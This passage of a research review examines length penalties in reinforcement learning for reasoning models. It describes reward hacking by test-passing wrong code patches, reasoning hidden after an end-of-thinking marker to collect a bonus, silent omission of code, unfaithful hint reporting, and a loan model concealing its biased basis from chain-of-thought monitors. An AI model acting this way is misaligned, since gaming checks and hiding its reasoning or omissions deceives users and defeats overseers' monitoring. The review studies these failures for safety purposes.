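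Ren and colleagues' lower shortcut rates could be too high. They treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, but that does not follow when shortcuts are uncommon. At the error rates above, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%, because there would be many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. Those error rates may not apply to the full set, since the labelled sample deliberately included extra suspected shortcuts.

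Some of the labels are also debatable. In another example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The match proves the answer is correct, because a number has only one prime factorisation, but Ren and colleagues call the method a shortcut.

A second experiment suggests that shortcuts still account for a real part of the models' scores. Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel considered shortcuts.

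The study examined models that were already trained and did not test a length penalty. A penalty would favour a shortcut only if it were shorter than the proper solution. A numerical search may not be shorter, but a remembered formula or answer probably is. Those two kinds made up 66% to 80% of the shortcuts in the four models for which Ren and colleagues give a breakdown. Suppose a remembered formula takes 600 tokens and its derivation takes 6,000, with a limit of 8,192. At a penalty weight of 0.3, the correct-only reward is 0.98 for the formula and 0.78 for the derivation.

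Ren and colleagues also conjecture that reinforcement learning may encourage shortcuts, but their comparison of successive model versions gives this little support. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so these trends do not refute the conjecture either.

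Checking each step for errors would not be enough, because a shortcut can consist entirely of correct steps. When Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on correct answers, it passed 15% of the shortcuts and flagged 53% of the sound solutions.

### Nine tokens and the same reward

A model can drop its reasoning even without a length penalty. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to read two research ideas and predict which one scored higher on a given benchmark. The Kimi team excluded questions like this, which have only two possible answers. The reward was 3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to a point for format. It had no length term, but responses could not exceed 3,600 tokens.

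After roughly 23,000 steps, responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Responses then shrank to nine tokens, enough for the required format and the answer but not for any reasoning. The reward recovered to about its earlier level while the model kept producing nine-token outputs.

The token limit may have triggered the switch. A response that runs out of tokens before it answers loses the correctness reward, so once the reasoning began to overrun, answering immediately would have scored much better than continuing. The pressure to be brief would then have come from a hard limit on every response, not from a penalty applied only to correct ones.

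Reasoning also helped little on this task. When Mule and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to output only the answer, it scored 77.1%, while their best model trained by reinforcement learning scored 72.7%. They count a prediction as correct only if it stays right when the two ideas swap places, so random guessing scores 25%. The recovered reward suggests that the nine-token outputs were real predictions. In the stopping rule, p₂ − p₁ was close to zero, so even a tiny length penalty would have favoured an immediate answer. On a test set built by other researchers, the best reasoning model beat the answer-only model by 67.5% to 63.4%, so reasoning may help more with unfamiliar comparisons.

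The case shows that rewarding correct answers does not by itself preserve reasoning. It cannot show that penalizing only correct answers removes reasoning, because no such penalty was applied. Such a penalty would have given the nine-token answers a further advantage, but this is also an inference.

Mule and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and adjusting another training setting. The model then repeated three or four sentences before answering, much as models padded their responses under the cosine reward. Fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning worked better. The explanations stayed coherent with one optimiser, but with another they shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent, even though neither description included a date.

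### Code that passes weak tests

Code can pass the tests that serve as its verifier without solving the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He had a language model write patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the fault, then ran each patch and compared its behavior with the reference fix's. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of the tasks had a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8%. One patch applied its security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

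Those patches were deliberate attacks, but Rajan found similar ones in ordinary training data. Developers had fine-tuned a coding model on 5,016 attempts, which they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result on a case mentioned in the task description, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two further model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, though no person checked the labels. One wrong fix made an exception for the exact path that the test inspected. Another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

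None of this involved a length penalty, and a special case is not always shorter than a proper fix. The lookup table was probably longer. Rajan also observes that "when a fix is small, the shortest test-passing patch is the fix". When the attacking model could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it.

A token penalty counts the reasoning that leads to a patch as well as the patch itself. A model that writes a special case for the tested input can skip finding the cause of the fault. A penalty applied only to correct answers should therefore favour the special case most strongly when finding the cause would take many tokens, even if the final patches are equally short.

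Tasks with weak tests can stay in the training data, unlike guessable questions, because the trainer can add tests. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same training data, Rajan's procedure produced a test that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. The trainer needs to run every new test on the reference fix, since 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote in an earlier experiment rejected the correct fix.

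### Reasoning outside the counted text

A model can also keep its reasoning and put it where the reward does not count it. Some models choose, question by question, whether to write a separate thinking section before the answer. To encourage them to skip it, trainers give a higher reward for correct answers without one. *Learning When to Think* (2025) introduced AutoThink, a method whose basic reward is:

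| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a thinking section | 1 | 0 |
| Without a thinking section | 2 | −1 |

This term depends on whether the answer is correct, but it applies to the presence of a thinking section rather than the number of tokens. The trainer classifies a response as non-thinking if it opens with the marker that ends the thinking section, so the model can write that marker first and then reason at length in what counts as its answer.

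On the guessable question, thinking in the proper place earns 0.75 on average. Skipping the thinking entirely earns 2 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.80. Moving the same reasoning past the marker keeps the success rate at 75% and earns 2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, more than either. Under this reward, moving the reasoning earns more than leaving it in place whenever the model succeeds more than half the time.

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found models reasoning in supposedly non-thinking responses. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the basic reward, the share of these responses containing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. They also tested a published AutoThink model from the first stage of its training. On AIME 2024, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as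 many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses. *Learning When to Think*, the paper that introduced AutoThink, lists reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker as a limitation.

Gan and colleagues' remedy is a separate token limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the final solutions that follow the thinking section in other responses to that question. A non-thinking response above the limit earns −2, even if correct. With this rule, non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens over five mathematics tests, and only 5.1% contained the telltale words at step 500. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% before training to 41.0%, and total length fell by more than half.

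This is direct evidence that a model can evade a compute term that depends on correctness, but the term was a bonus for skipping a section rather than a per-token penalty. If the penalty covers the whole response, the model gains nothing by moving text between sections, because every token still counts. The risk remains when the penalty covers only the reasoning section, as it did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

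## What models leave out after training with a correct-only penalty

A penalty that covers the whole response also pushes the model to shorten its answer. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, because the verifier checks only the final result and the text around it can shrink. On other tasks, the user wants the text itself. A model that has learned to write less on mathematics may leave out some of what the user wanted, and the correctness condition can't prevent this on tasks that weren't in training.

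### Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

In early 2026, a small team looked for side effects of this kind by training two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on 2,400 mathematics problems. The team used Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward and, like them, did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. The penalty counted tokens in both the chain of thought and the answer. The main runs lasted 100 steps, with penalty weights α up to 0.4, and runs with α = 0 showed the effects of reinforcement learning without the penalty.

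The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B generated about 15% as many tokens as the original. The team could not shorten responses further without damaging the model's abilities. Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold, but the team sampled only one response to each of the 30 problems at each checkpoint. The standard error of such a score is about 9 percentage points, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

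### Checking paragraphs instead of words

In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model recited the text and checked each word, and it was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it was right in 84.

In eight of the 16 failures, the model considered each paragraph as a whole, noticed nothing and reported zero errors. The other eight are close to the original model's six failures, so this quicker method accounts for most of the lost accuracy. The model chose the method at the start of its chain of thought, so the penalty had apparently changed how it planned the task as well as how many words it used to carry out a plan.

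When the team told the model to think step by step, it went back to checking individual words. Training had changed the model's default method without removing the old one. Adding this instruction to the prompt is easy, but users would have to know that they needed it.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, all the attempts used the same text and the same misspelling, so the result is weak evidence about spelling checks in general. The team also compared the penalised model with the original model instead of the version trained at α = 0, so reinforcement learning itself could have caused some of the change.

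Adding spelling tasks to the training data should help, because a check that misses the error would earn no reward. Accuracy might still not return to 94%, though. At α = 0.4, a method that is 75% accurate and one standard deviation shorter than average would still earn slightly more reward than one that is 94% accurate and one standard deviation longer.

### Missing methods in refactored code

The team's other close study used a code refactoring benchmark. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. In each task, the model receives a class, which groups related functions called methods. It has to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that calls it, and return the complete, working result.

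The team compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and its most compressed version, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6. Each model made 50 attempts at each task. On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the standalone function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped just before where the extracted method had been, leaving out every method after that point.

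None of the missing methods needed changes. To test whether this affected the model's behaviour, the team reordered each class so that a later method called the extracted one and had to be edited. The compressed model's performance then recovered fully. The team concludes that the model still did the essential work and skipped only the copying of existing code, and calls this a nuanced form of laziness.

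This reading has some merit. If the model had simply learned to stop early, reordering the methods should not have helped. Many programmers would also rather receive only the changed lines than a full copy of the file.

But the task asked for the full code, including the unchanged methods. A user who pastes the answer over the old class deletes those working methods, and any code that calls them will fail. Unlike skipping a second check of a sum, leaving out the methods makes the answer wrong.

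The reordering test also does not show how much the model would still omit. The model may copy the class as far as the last method that needs an edit and then stop. If so, moving such a method towards the end would restore most of the class, but the model would still leave out any methods after it. Placing several unrelated methods after the last required edit would test this.

The compressed model had 60 more training steps than the version without a penalty, so the comparison does not exactly isolate the penalty's effect. Still, the pattern is what the reward would favour if the habit carried over from mathematics, since copying code uses many tokens without new reasoning.

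The team asked another language model to read the chains of thought and identify which attempts would omit methods. It could not, because the reasoning model never wrote down a decision to leave anything out. A simple program could catch this fault by comparing the method names in the original class with those in the answer. If the verifier used in training included this check, an answer with missing methods would count as wrong and lose its reward for brevity.

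### The dispute over planted hints

Length penalties might also affect whether a model's chain of thought reports what influenced its answer, a property often called faithfulness. A common test uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model answers each question once without help and once with a planted hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. When the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which it does.

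Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 questions with their 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a response as faithful if it contained a term such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Switched answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62.2% |
| α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model without long reasoning | 30.1% |

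They conclude that compressed models are generally less faithful, though still much more faithful than the instruction-tuned model. Faithfulness does not decline further beyond α = 0.1. The comparison also lacks a model trained at α = 0, so reinforcement learning itself, rather than the penalty, might have caused part of the decline.

The 2026 team objects that a keyword match cannot distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting that it mattered. A model might write that the professor favours D, say that it must solve the problem independently, and then choose D anyway. The keyword match counts that response as faithful. The team instead had a language model judge whether the chain of thought used the hint as a reason for the answer.

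By that measure, faithfulness rose with the penalty weight, even in the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. In the team's own two models, it rose with both the weight and the number of training steps. When the team counted mentions instead, it reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model, so the disagreement comes mostly from how faithfulness is measured.

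Mentions of the hint can fall while open reliance on it rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 switched answers mention the hint before training, and 20 of them rely on it openly. After training, 50 mention it and 30 rely on it openly.

Scores were also quite different depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the team had to try several positions before it could reproduce the earlier figures. In its main tests, it put the hint in the middle of the question, where the model switched its answer most often. The score covers only switched answers, so moving the hint also changes which questions are included, and scores from tests with different placements are not comparable.

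The judge is the better measure of honesty, because a response that mentions the hint in passing and then claims not to have relied on it can mislead a reader. A mention is still useful to someone monitoring the model, since it shows that the hint was there and might have influenced the answer. In Arora and Zanette's results, the share of switched answers without either keyword rose from 38% to 48% at α = 0.4, though some of those responses may have referred to the hint in other words.

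Neither measure shows how often the model follows hints. A model that followed twice as many hints but said so each time would score as perfectly faithful. Some switches also happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and then it has no hint use to report. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reduces this problem by using only questions the model got right at least twice in four attempts without a hint.

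### How much of the rise comes from shorter responses

Shorter responses tended to be more faithful even before training, so a penalised model might score higher just because it writes more of them. To test this, the team grouped Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length and measured the original model's faithfulness in each group. The team then calculated what the original model would have scored with the penalised model's mix of lengths.

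Suppose the original model writes equal numbers of short and long responses, and is faithful in 40% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Its overall faithfulness score is then 30%. If the penalised model writes 80% short responses, the change in length alone would raise the score to 36%. If its actual score is 45%, then 6 of the 15 additional points come from the change in length and 9 come from other causes.

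The team found that, with the strongest penalty, about 59% of the rise in faithfulness was not explained by changes in response length. Responses of the same length were more likely to be faithful after training than before.

This rules out the possibility that the trained model merely chooses the original model's shorter responses, but it does not prove that the model became more honest. After training, a 500-token response may contain what previously took 1,000 tokens. It may also answer a harder question than a 500-token response did before, so responses of equal length are not directly comparable. Matching them by question as well as length would be a stricter test.

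When a model had switched its answer, the team also showed it the chain of thought and asked directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They then asked whether the model could confirm that it had not relied on the hint. A model scored 1 for admitting the influence both times and 0.5 for admitting it once. When the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalised model admitted its influence more often than the original model did. The difference remained when both models read the same chains of thought, which the original model had written.

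Asking both ways prevents a model that always says yes from scoring above 0.5. But a model that answers at random also averages 0.5, so a score that rises towards 0.5 could reflect less consistent answers rather than more honest ones. The penalised model may also have become better at recognising reliance in a text, which is different from reporting what influenced the model itself.

It is unclear why a penalty applied during training on mathematics should have this effect. The training problems contained no hints, so the reward could not favour admitting to one. One possible explanation is that openly accepting a hint takes fewer words than disputing it and then choosing the same answer. The team also found that, among responses of similar length from the model trained without a penalty, those that used "wait" more often were more likely to be faithful. The team speculates that the model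 sometimes goes back and forth between two answers until it cites the hint to choose between them, but it found no good evidence for this.

Stronger penalties could reverse the improvement if they shorten responses below the range where faithfulness peaks. That range was the same in every version of Qwen3-4B, and faithfulness was lower on either side of it. In the extreme case, a model that writes no reasoning cannot acknowledge anything in it.

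### Curt refusals and ordinary chat

The team also gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. A judge sorted the replies into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusals with an explanation and curt refusals. Training with a weight of α = 0.4 instead of 0 raised the share of curt refusals by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model from Arora and Zanette, and 3 for the Nemotron model. Refusals with an explanation became less common, while compliance changed little and in no consistent direction.

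The models therefore refused about as often as before but explained themselves less. The missing explanation may matter little when a request is plainly fraudulent. It matters more when the model has misunderstood a legitimate request, because the user can't see the misunderstanding and correct it.

The team found almost no difference on ordinary conversations between Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty and Qwen3-4B trained without it. A judge compared the two models' answers to 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real chats, looking for confident falsehoods, confusion, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. With 100 requests, this test could detect only large differences. If a fault appeared in 10% of one model's answers and 15% of the other's, the difference would be about one standard error.

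The team found no side effect that it considered critically bad. That description is fair, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters, the training covered only mathematics, and the evidence of shortcuts comes from one text and two coding tasks. The unchanged chat results are reassuring about tone and clarity, but much less so about long tasks in which completeness matters, because the omissions appeared in those tasks.

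### Monitoring shorter reasoning

Developers increasingly use a second model to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning. This is a prediction, not a measured effect.

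The prediction is plausible because a shorter text has less room for clues, but length alone is a poor guide to monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines how monitorability changes when models train on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. The models were also consistently less monitorable on harder tasks. The context-length result is evidence against assuming that more reasoning always gives a monitor more information, but it does not show that length penalties are safe, because a longer context limit is not the opposite of a length penalty.

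Reinforcement learning without a length penalty may have little effect on concealment. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* compares checkpoints from successive training stages, using 20 responses to each of 100 questions. The model followed hints most often, and admitted to it most often, after supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowered both rates. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced hint-following further but did not meaningfully change how often the model concealed a hint's influence. This fits the 2026 team's view that the penalty itself caused the rise in faithfulness, although the two studies used different models and training data.

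Arora and Zanette counted words associated with checking, backtracking and trying another approach in responses to MATH-500. At α = 0.4, the average number of checks per response fell from 4.6 to 1.2 and backtracks from 19.1 to 6.4. Much of this drop came from shorter responses, which averaged 59% fewer tokens, but checks also fell by about 38% relative to length, and backtracks by about 19%. If these counts are representative, the model cut its checking by more than its other text, and a monitor would see fewer places where a model questions its own work.

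Sometimes the penalty removes work from the chain of thought that also appears in the answer. In one example from Arora and Zanette, the model converts dollars into pounds and euros. At α = 0.2, it does the arithmetic in its chain of thought and repeats it in the answer. At α = 0.4, the chain of thought only lists the steps in words, and all the arithmetic appears in the answer. The user still gets the full calculation, but a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss it.

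Giving the monitor more information would solve that problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes that a monitor can also observe a model's actions, outputs and internal activations. In the refactoring tests, a monitor that was better at reading the chain of thought would probably not have helped, because the decision to omit methods did not appear there. A monitor that compared the answer with the original code could easily have found the omission.

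Models can also leave out their real reasons when they are under no pressure to be brief. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that researchers trained to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to base its decisions entirely on the chosen attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. The researchers describe this work as incomplete, but it suggests that length penalties are not the only reason models leave out how they reached an answer.

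In the loan task, the reasoning had little effect on the decision, so removing it would hardly change the chance of a correct answer. A correct-only penalty would therefore favour leaving it out. The monitor would lose an unreliable account of the decision, along with any clues it contained.
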